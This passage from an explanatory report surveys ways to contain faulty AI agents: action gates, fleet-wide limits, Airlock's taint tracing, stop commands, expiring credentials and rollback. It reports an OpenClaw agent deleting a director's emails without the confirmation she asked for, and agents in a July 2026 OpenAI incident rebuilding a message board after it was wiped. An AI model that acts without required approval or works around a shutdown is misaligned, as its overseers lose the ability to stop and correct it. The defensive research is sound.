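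Chen and colleagues also tested rules added after deployment, and the gate handled 27 of the 30 cases correctly. The three errors came from imprecise matching, such as treating a few digits as part of a stored phone number.

### Results on 300 and 1,220 cases

Chen and colleagues wrote the first test themselves. It has 172 actions that the gate should block and 128 that it should allow. The second test has 1,220 proposed tool calls based on AgentDojo, the set of simulated workplaces. OpenAgentFlow gave the correct result for 94.0% of the cases in the first test and 97.6% in the second.

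| Test | System | Harmful actions blocked | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 cases | OpenAgentFlow | 164 of 172 (95.3%) | 10 of 128 (7.8%) |
| 300 cases | AgentSpec with the session history | 162 of 172 (94.2%) | 11 of 128 (8.6%) |
| 300 cases | AgentSpec with only the current action | 0 of 172 | 0 of 128 |
| 1,220 cases | OpenAgentFlow | 340 of 352 (96.6%) | 17 of 868 (2.0%) |
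| 1,220 cases | Its larger model alone, on every case | 347 of 352 (98.6%) | 99 of 868 (11.4%) |

In the first test, AgentSpec's rule language blocked nothing when it had only the current action, but almost as much as OpenAgentFlow when it had the history. Having the history mattered far more than the choice of system, at least on these cases. On a harder set of 200, OpenAgentFlow had a clearer advantage. It blocked 3 of 47 legitimate actions, while AgentSpec with the history blocked 11.

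The first two stages handled 280 of the 300 cases correctly without a language model, typically in well under a millisecond. They missed all ten cases with a disguised sensitive value and wrongly blocked all ten harmless values that looked sensitive, such as order numbers. The complete system corrected only two of these 20 errors.

In the second test, OpenAgentFlow's four stages sent only 502 actions to the larger model. They missed 12 harmful actions, compared with five for the larger model alone, but wrongly blocked far fewer legitimate ones. Even so, if 20 of a company's 10,000 daily actions were harmful, at OpenAgentFlow's error rates the company would catch 19 of them and get about 196 false alarms a day.

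The second test is also weak evidence that OpenAgentFlow would stop the payroll leak, because each case ran as a separate session and the test made little use of the stage that matches values with earlier ones. The closest evidence comes from three short chains of actions involving contact details, in which the gate blocked the leaks and allowed the safe steps. In a test on simulated Android phones, where agents acted for themselves, the gate blocked 82.5% of attacks.

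### What OpenAgentFlow can't reach

Like any gate, OpenAgentFlow governs only actions that pass through it. Its history also omits data that an agent reads from a system without the recording software, such as a salary.

A value can also change on the way. If the finance agent adds up 12 salaries, the total won't match any of them, so the second stage would probably miss it. The labels in Fides would follow the payroll data into the total, but they would also stop many harmless reports. The history also covers only one session, so a report that the sales agent sends in a new session next week might not be connected to the payroll data.

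Chen and colleagues also exclude unrecorded permission. If the finance director has agreed by phone to send salaries to an auditor, the gate may block a legitimate email. OpenAgentFlow also doesn't check whether each email or web page an agent reads is malicious. It intervenes only when an agent attempts a harmful action, and by then a false claim may already have reached several agents.

### Limits on totals

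Some harm appears only when someone adds up what all the agents have done. Lotfi and colleagues give the example of an agent that manages a mobile network and repeatedly takes a little capacity from the emergency services. No attacker is involved and every change passes its own check, but together the changes leave the emergency services without enough capacity for too long. In another example, also without an attacker, a hospital agent speeds up several discharges, each for a good reason, but together they cause the hospital to break a rule about how long it must observe patients overall.

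The remedy is to count across the whole fleet. A company might start with limits like these:

| What the company counts | Possible limit | Harm it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Payments to one supplier, by all agents | 20,000 euros in any 24 hours without approval | Ten agents each paying 4,800 euros |
| Customer records sent outside the company | 200 in any 24 hours | Several agents each leaking a small batch |
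| Changes to the supplier register | Five in any 24 hours | A gradual takeover of suppliers' accounts |
| Messages between agents on one task | 100 | Agents that keep asking each other for help and use up the budget |

With the first limit, four of the ten payments go through, totaling 19,200 euros, and the gate holds the fifth. The count has to come from the gate's or the bank's records, because an agent that has lost its records can't report its earlier payments. The gate also has to reserve each amount before it approves a payment, as with a budget shared by sub-agents.

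If a daily limit resets at midnight, agents can spend the full amount at 23:59 and again two minutes later. Counting spending over the previous 24 hours prevents this. A thief can still take a little every day without reaching the daily limit, so the company also needs a monthly limit.

A shared limit creates a new way for one agent to harm the others. If a faulty purchasing agent uses up the shared limit by 9 a.m., the other nine agents can't pay anyone for the rest of the day. Giving each agent a smaller limit within the total reduces this risk, though some of the total will go unused on days when one agent is busy and the rest are idle.

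There is less evidence for limits on totals than for checks at handovers. Lotfi and colleagues set out a research agenda but report no measurements. They note that existing tools for enforcing rules over a sequence of actions work on one agent at a time. Spending is the easiest place to start because amounts in euros are simple to add up. For the hospital, someone first has to turn the observation rule into a number that software can track across every discharge.

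## How can a fault be contained after other agents have used it?

Suppose the contract agent puts a wrong account number in a report, and the purchasing agent reads it before an employee notices the error. If the company stops only the contract agent, the purchasing agent can still pay the wrong account, but stopping every agent also halts work that never involved the number. To avoid both problems, the company has to find out which agents used the number and block only the actions that would use it.

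### How Airlock traces a fault

Airlock, a system that Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) describe in *AIRLOCK*, does this in four steps:

1. It arranges permissions as a tree, in which each agent can pass on no more authority than it has. A supervising program on each machine holds the credentials, so agents can't reach devices or services without it.
2. The supervising programs log every task, message, read and action. A central coordinator combines the logs into a record of which outputs each task used.
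3. When an alert names a bad item, Airlock follows the record forward. Every task that used the item is tainted, and so is every task that used a tainted task's output. A task that read an earlier, correct version is not.
4. Airlock contains the tainted work. Its default is full quarantine, which pauses tainted tasks, blocks their outgoing actions and holds what they have produced. The alternative, a minimum cut, blocks only the routes to harmful actions.

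The third step is a form of taint tracing, an established technique. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as tagging data with its origin and carrying the tag through every stage. Taint tracing tends to mark too much data as tainted. Airlock assumes that a task used all its inputs unless the task declares which ones it used. In a trial with three coding agents, Airlock marked 11 of the 22 entries on a shared board as tainted because of three outdated texts.

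### The minimum cut

A minimum cut is the cheapest set of blocks that leaves no route from the bad data to a harmful action. Suppose the purchasing agent has read the wrong account number and is about to message a freight agent, which can also make payments. The number can reach the bank by two routes:

- purchasing agent → bank
- purchasing agent → freight agent → bank

The cost of each block, in this invented example, is the number of healthy tasks it would stop.

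| Block | Routes it closes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the purchasing agent | Both | 9 |
| Revoke the purchasing agent's permission to pay | Direct | 3 |
| Hold the message to the freight agent | Through the freight agent | 1 |
| Revoke the freight agent's permission to pay | Through the freight agent | 4 |
| Block all payments | Both | 20 |

The complete set with the lowest penalty, 4, is to revoke the purchasing agent's permission and hold the message. The purchasing agent can still answer questions about invoices.

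However, a block is useless if it arrives too late. Airlock counts a block only if:

current time + planning time + delivery time < earliest time the step could happen

By default, it allows 0.05 seconds for planning and 0.4 seconds for delivery. If the message will reach the freight agent in 0.3 seconds, neither holding it nor pausing the purchasing agent counts as a way to stop it. If at least two seconds remain before either agent can pay, the lowest-cost set is now to revoke both agents' permission to pay, at a cost of 7.

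Agents keep working while these orders are in transit, so Airlock puts temporary holds around the tainted work. It lifts the holds it doesn't need only after the machines have confirmed them and sent their logs. In the main tests, it took a median of 0.18 seconds to reach that point.

### The smart-home experiment

Zhan and colleagues tested Airlock on a smart-home service with three agents. A planner wrote a schedule with a wrong entry. An assistant read the schedule, answered users' questions and controlled a lamp. An unrelated automation agent controlled two other devices and never read the schedule. The alert came 15 seconds after the assistant started work. The table shows the average results of five runs per method.

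| Response to the late alert | Tainted lamp commands | Tainted answers | Commands by the unrelated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No containment | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Reject the planner's faulty output | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Cut the planner's future connections | 11 | 33 | 10 |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
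| Airlock, minimum cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Rejecting the faulty output worked perfectly when the alert came before the assistant had read the schedule. It had no effect when the alert came afterward, because the wrong entry was already in the assistant's memory.

Stopping the team did exactly as well here as full quarantine, so this experiment alone doesn't justify Airlock's extra machinery. The minimum cut let the assistant keep answering, but nearly all its answers relied on the bad schedule and none were correct. Zhan and colleagues classed answers as harmless. A company whose employees act on an agent's answers should class those answers as actions to block.

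Airlock's advantage is clearer when a fault crosses from one team to another. This table covers 54 runs of seven-agent workflows:

| Response | Runs with no tainted action after the alert | Healthy work kept (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the faulty output | 3 | 100% |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 15 | 99% |
| Stop every task downstream in the plan | 54 | 38% |
| Trace, then hold only tainted items and actions | 54 | 94% |
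| Airlock, full quarantine | 54 | 83% |
| Airlock, minimum cut | 54 | 100% |

Tracing seems to matter much more than the minimum cut, since the simpler method in the fourth row also stopped every tainted action and kept most of the work. In a paired comparison, the difference in how much work the minimum cut and full quarantine kept could easily be due to chance. But in ten runs where tainted agents continued to start new tasks, the minimum cut kept all the healthy work, while full quarantine kept 54%.

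The evaluation covers 1,832 runs on the test machines, 161 runs of a physical smart-home application with language models, and 24,266 simulated records. The main comparisons used scripted workers, but the application used current models, including Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5. The models accepted a corrupted calendar booking every time they read one. In 20 runs without containment, four of the models carried out 75 wrong actions after the alert, compared with none with Airlock. When the corrupted booking had reached the whole team, the assistant answered five of six questions correctly under the minimum cut and none under full quarantine.

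### What Airlock depends on

A person or system has to raise the alert. In most of these tests, the researchers raised it themselves and named the true source of the fault. When Airlock received only a symptom, such as a bad output further down the chain, and started from its best guess at the source, it prevented all later harm in 27 of 36 runs. It failed in all nine runs of one workflow, where the original fault had also spread along other branches.

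Airlock's own detectors flagged 35 of 36 faults in which an agent exceeded its permissions or time limit. A wrong account number breaks neither limit, so a grounding check or an employee would have to raise the alert.

Traps are another source of alerts. In *Optional Traps* (2026), a gateway offered attacking agents a fake credential and revoked any agent that used it. In one test, it cut off three agents and denied their next 58 requests, while other agents kept their access. In another test, a legitimate agent that already had the right key chose the fake one and lost its access. If an alert can be wrong, a reversible pause is a better first response than permanent revocation.

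Airlock also needs every message and action to pass through its supervising programs, and those programs' logs to arrive promptly. In a stress test with 63 agents, the logs fell behind, typically by 27 to 91 seconds, and 21 of 22 runs had at least one tainted action after the alert. Airlock still reported that it couldn't confirm containment, and it kept its holds in place.

The third assumption is that the faulty agent doesn't adapt to avoid the controls. Zhan and colleagues cite the July 2026 OpenAI incident as a reason to build Airlock, but the agents in that incident did something close to adapting. OpenAI halted the experiments and wiped the repository that agents had turned into a message board. Within two days, newly started agents had built another message board, where about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

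### Do stop commands work?

Containment fails if an agent keeps acting after a stop command. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent began deleting the email of Summer Yue, a director at Meta responsible for AI alignment. According to Krebs on Security (2026), Yue had told the agent to confirm before acting, but couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. A typed "stop" is only another message to the model, so a stop control has to work outside the model.

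Built-in controls can fail too. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. Five could hold an action for approval, but all five let a second action from the same step go ahead during the wait. In one demonstration, a request reached an outside service half a second before the scripted rejection. Each of the six also had a case where a tool finished its work after the program had reported the task as cancelled.

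Khan then had live models choose the actions. In 215 of 1,200 runs (18%), a consequential action went through while approval was pending. With a separate gate outside the framework, this happened in none of the runs. The 18% rate is not an estimate of how often the problem occurs in practice, because Khan chose tasks likely to trigger it and put the approval and the action on parallel branches. On an independent benchmark, models usually took consequential steps one at a time.

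Even a developer who sets out to make stopping reliable can fall short. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) checked a self-built agent program against 30 requirements. The program failed 14, including the requirement that a stop must take effect everywhere. Under the rules of the Model Context Protocol, which Zhan and colleagues quote, the receiver of a cancellation "is not obligated to actually stop the work".

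Cancelled work can also continue in another system. Suppose the purchasing agent has put a payment in another company's queue. The company cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the agent's program exit, but the queue still delivers the payment. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a fence at each service that rejects anything relying on the cancelled authority. In a small scripted test, the late action went through in all three runs without a fence and in neither of the two standard runs with one. The system also reports "indeterminate" when evidence is missing, instead of assuming success. Getting every fence in place may be difficult because different companies may control the places where a stop has to happen (*The Law of Stop*, 2026).

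### Credentials that need constant renewal

A company can cut off agents without sending each one a stop command if their credentials expire unless renewed. In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026), each parent agent sends its sub-agents a signed "heartbeat" every ten seconds. A service accepts a sub-agent's request only if it includes a recent heartbeat, which the service can check with its own clock and the parent's public key. Once the parent stops sending heartbeats, all its sub-agents lose access within 40 seconds.

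That is 90 times shorter than with one-hour tokens, but only about seven times shorter than with five-minute credentials. In a test with 49 agents on four levels, all lost access within the predicted time. Deochake works for a security vendor, but the limit follows fairly directly from the design, provided the clocks agree and nobody steals the parent's key.

Stopping an agent's heartbeats removes access down the tree of authority, but bad data can move between branches. If the contract agent isn't the purchasing agent's parent, stopping its heartbeats won't prevent the wrong payment. Stopping the heartbeats of a parent they share would prevent it, but healthy sub-agents would lose access too. They would also lose access if a network failure blocked the heartbeats.

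### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker halts work automatically when a measurement crosses a limit. Ordinary software often uses the error rate, which works poorly for agents. *Agent Mesh* (2026) found that agents mostly failed by repeating successful calls that no longer changed the outcome. One loop ran to 54 calls. A breaker that counted errors would never have tripped on these loops, so it makes more sense to measure progress.

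For harmful actions, the breaker has to count the actions themselves, as a fleet-wide spending limit does, and it can respond in stages. For example, a company might require approval for all payments once agents have made three payments to new accounts within an hour, and halt all payments after ten. This breaker doesn't need a record of which agent read what, so it is much easier to build than Airlock, but it can't stop the first wrong payment.

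### Undoing what has already happened

None of these methods recovers money that has left the account. The usual approach is compensation, which pairs each step with a second action that reverses its effects as far as possible. The company can cancel a delivery it has booked. It can ask for a payment back, but the recipient may refuse. It can't unsend an email, so it can only send a correction.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions before they run by whether a company can reverse them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit permission for those it cannot reverse. It also warns that undoing an action's effects is hard when several agents act at once. For example, if a freight agent has booked a lorry because of a payment, reversing the payment does not cancel the booking.

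Asking an agent to undo its own actions is risky because, as *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) points out, the model has to infer what to undo from its context and the tool descriptions. *SagaLLM* (2025) saves each step's inputs and outputs so that the steps can be undone even if the original agent is no longer available. For a payment, it seems safest to write the reversal in ordinary code beforehand and fill in the saved details when it is needed.

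Rolling back the agent's own state can add to the harm. When Zhan and colleagues used LangGraph to return to a point before the fault and run the work again, no tainted action followed the alert, but the agents repeated 25 actions in the outside world. If those had been payments, suppliers could have been paid twice. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found rollback in only 27 of 435 works.

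The smart-home assistant gave no correct answers after the late alert, which shows that memory needs its own repair. Deleting a wrong account number isn't enough if the agent has already copied it into other notes, and wiping the whole memory also destroys correct information. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that traces the notes and decisions that came from a faulty memory. It keeps those with independent support and repeats only the steps needed for the corrected answer.

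On 150 test cases, this method produced a correct answer 85.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% for the best alternative, in which a language model judged what to repair. It also kept every sound memory. But the failure came back in 26.6% of cases when the agent used the repaired memory again, compared with 12.1% for the alternative, which repeated more of the work. Someone must identify the faulty memory before the software can repair it. After a repair like this, the company should rerun the task that failed, with payments switched off, before it lets the agent pay anyone.
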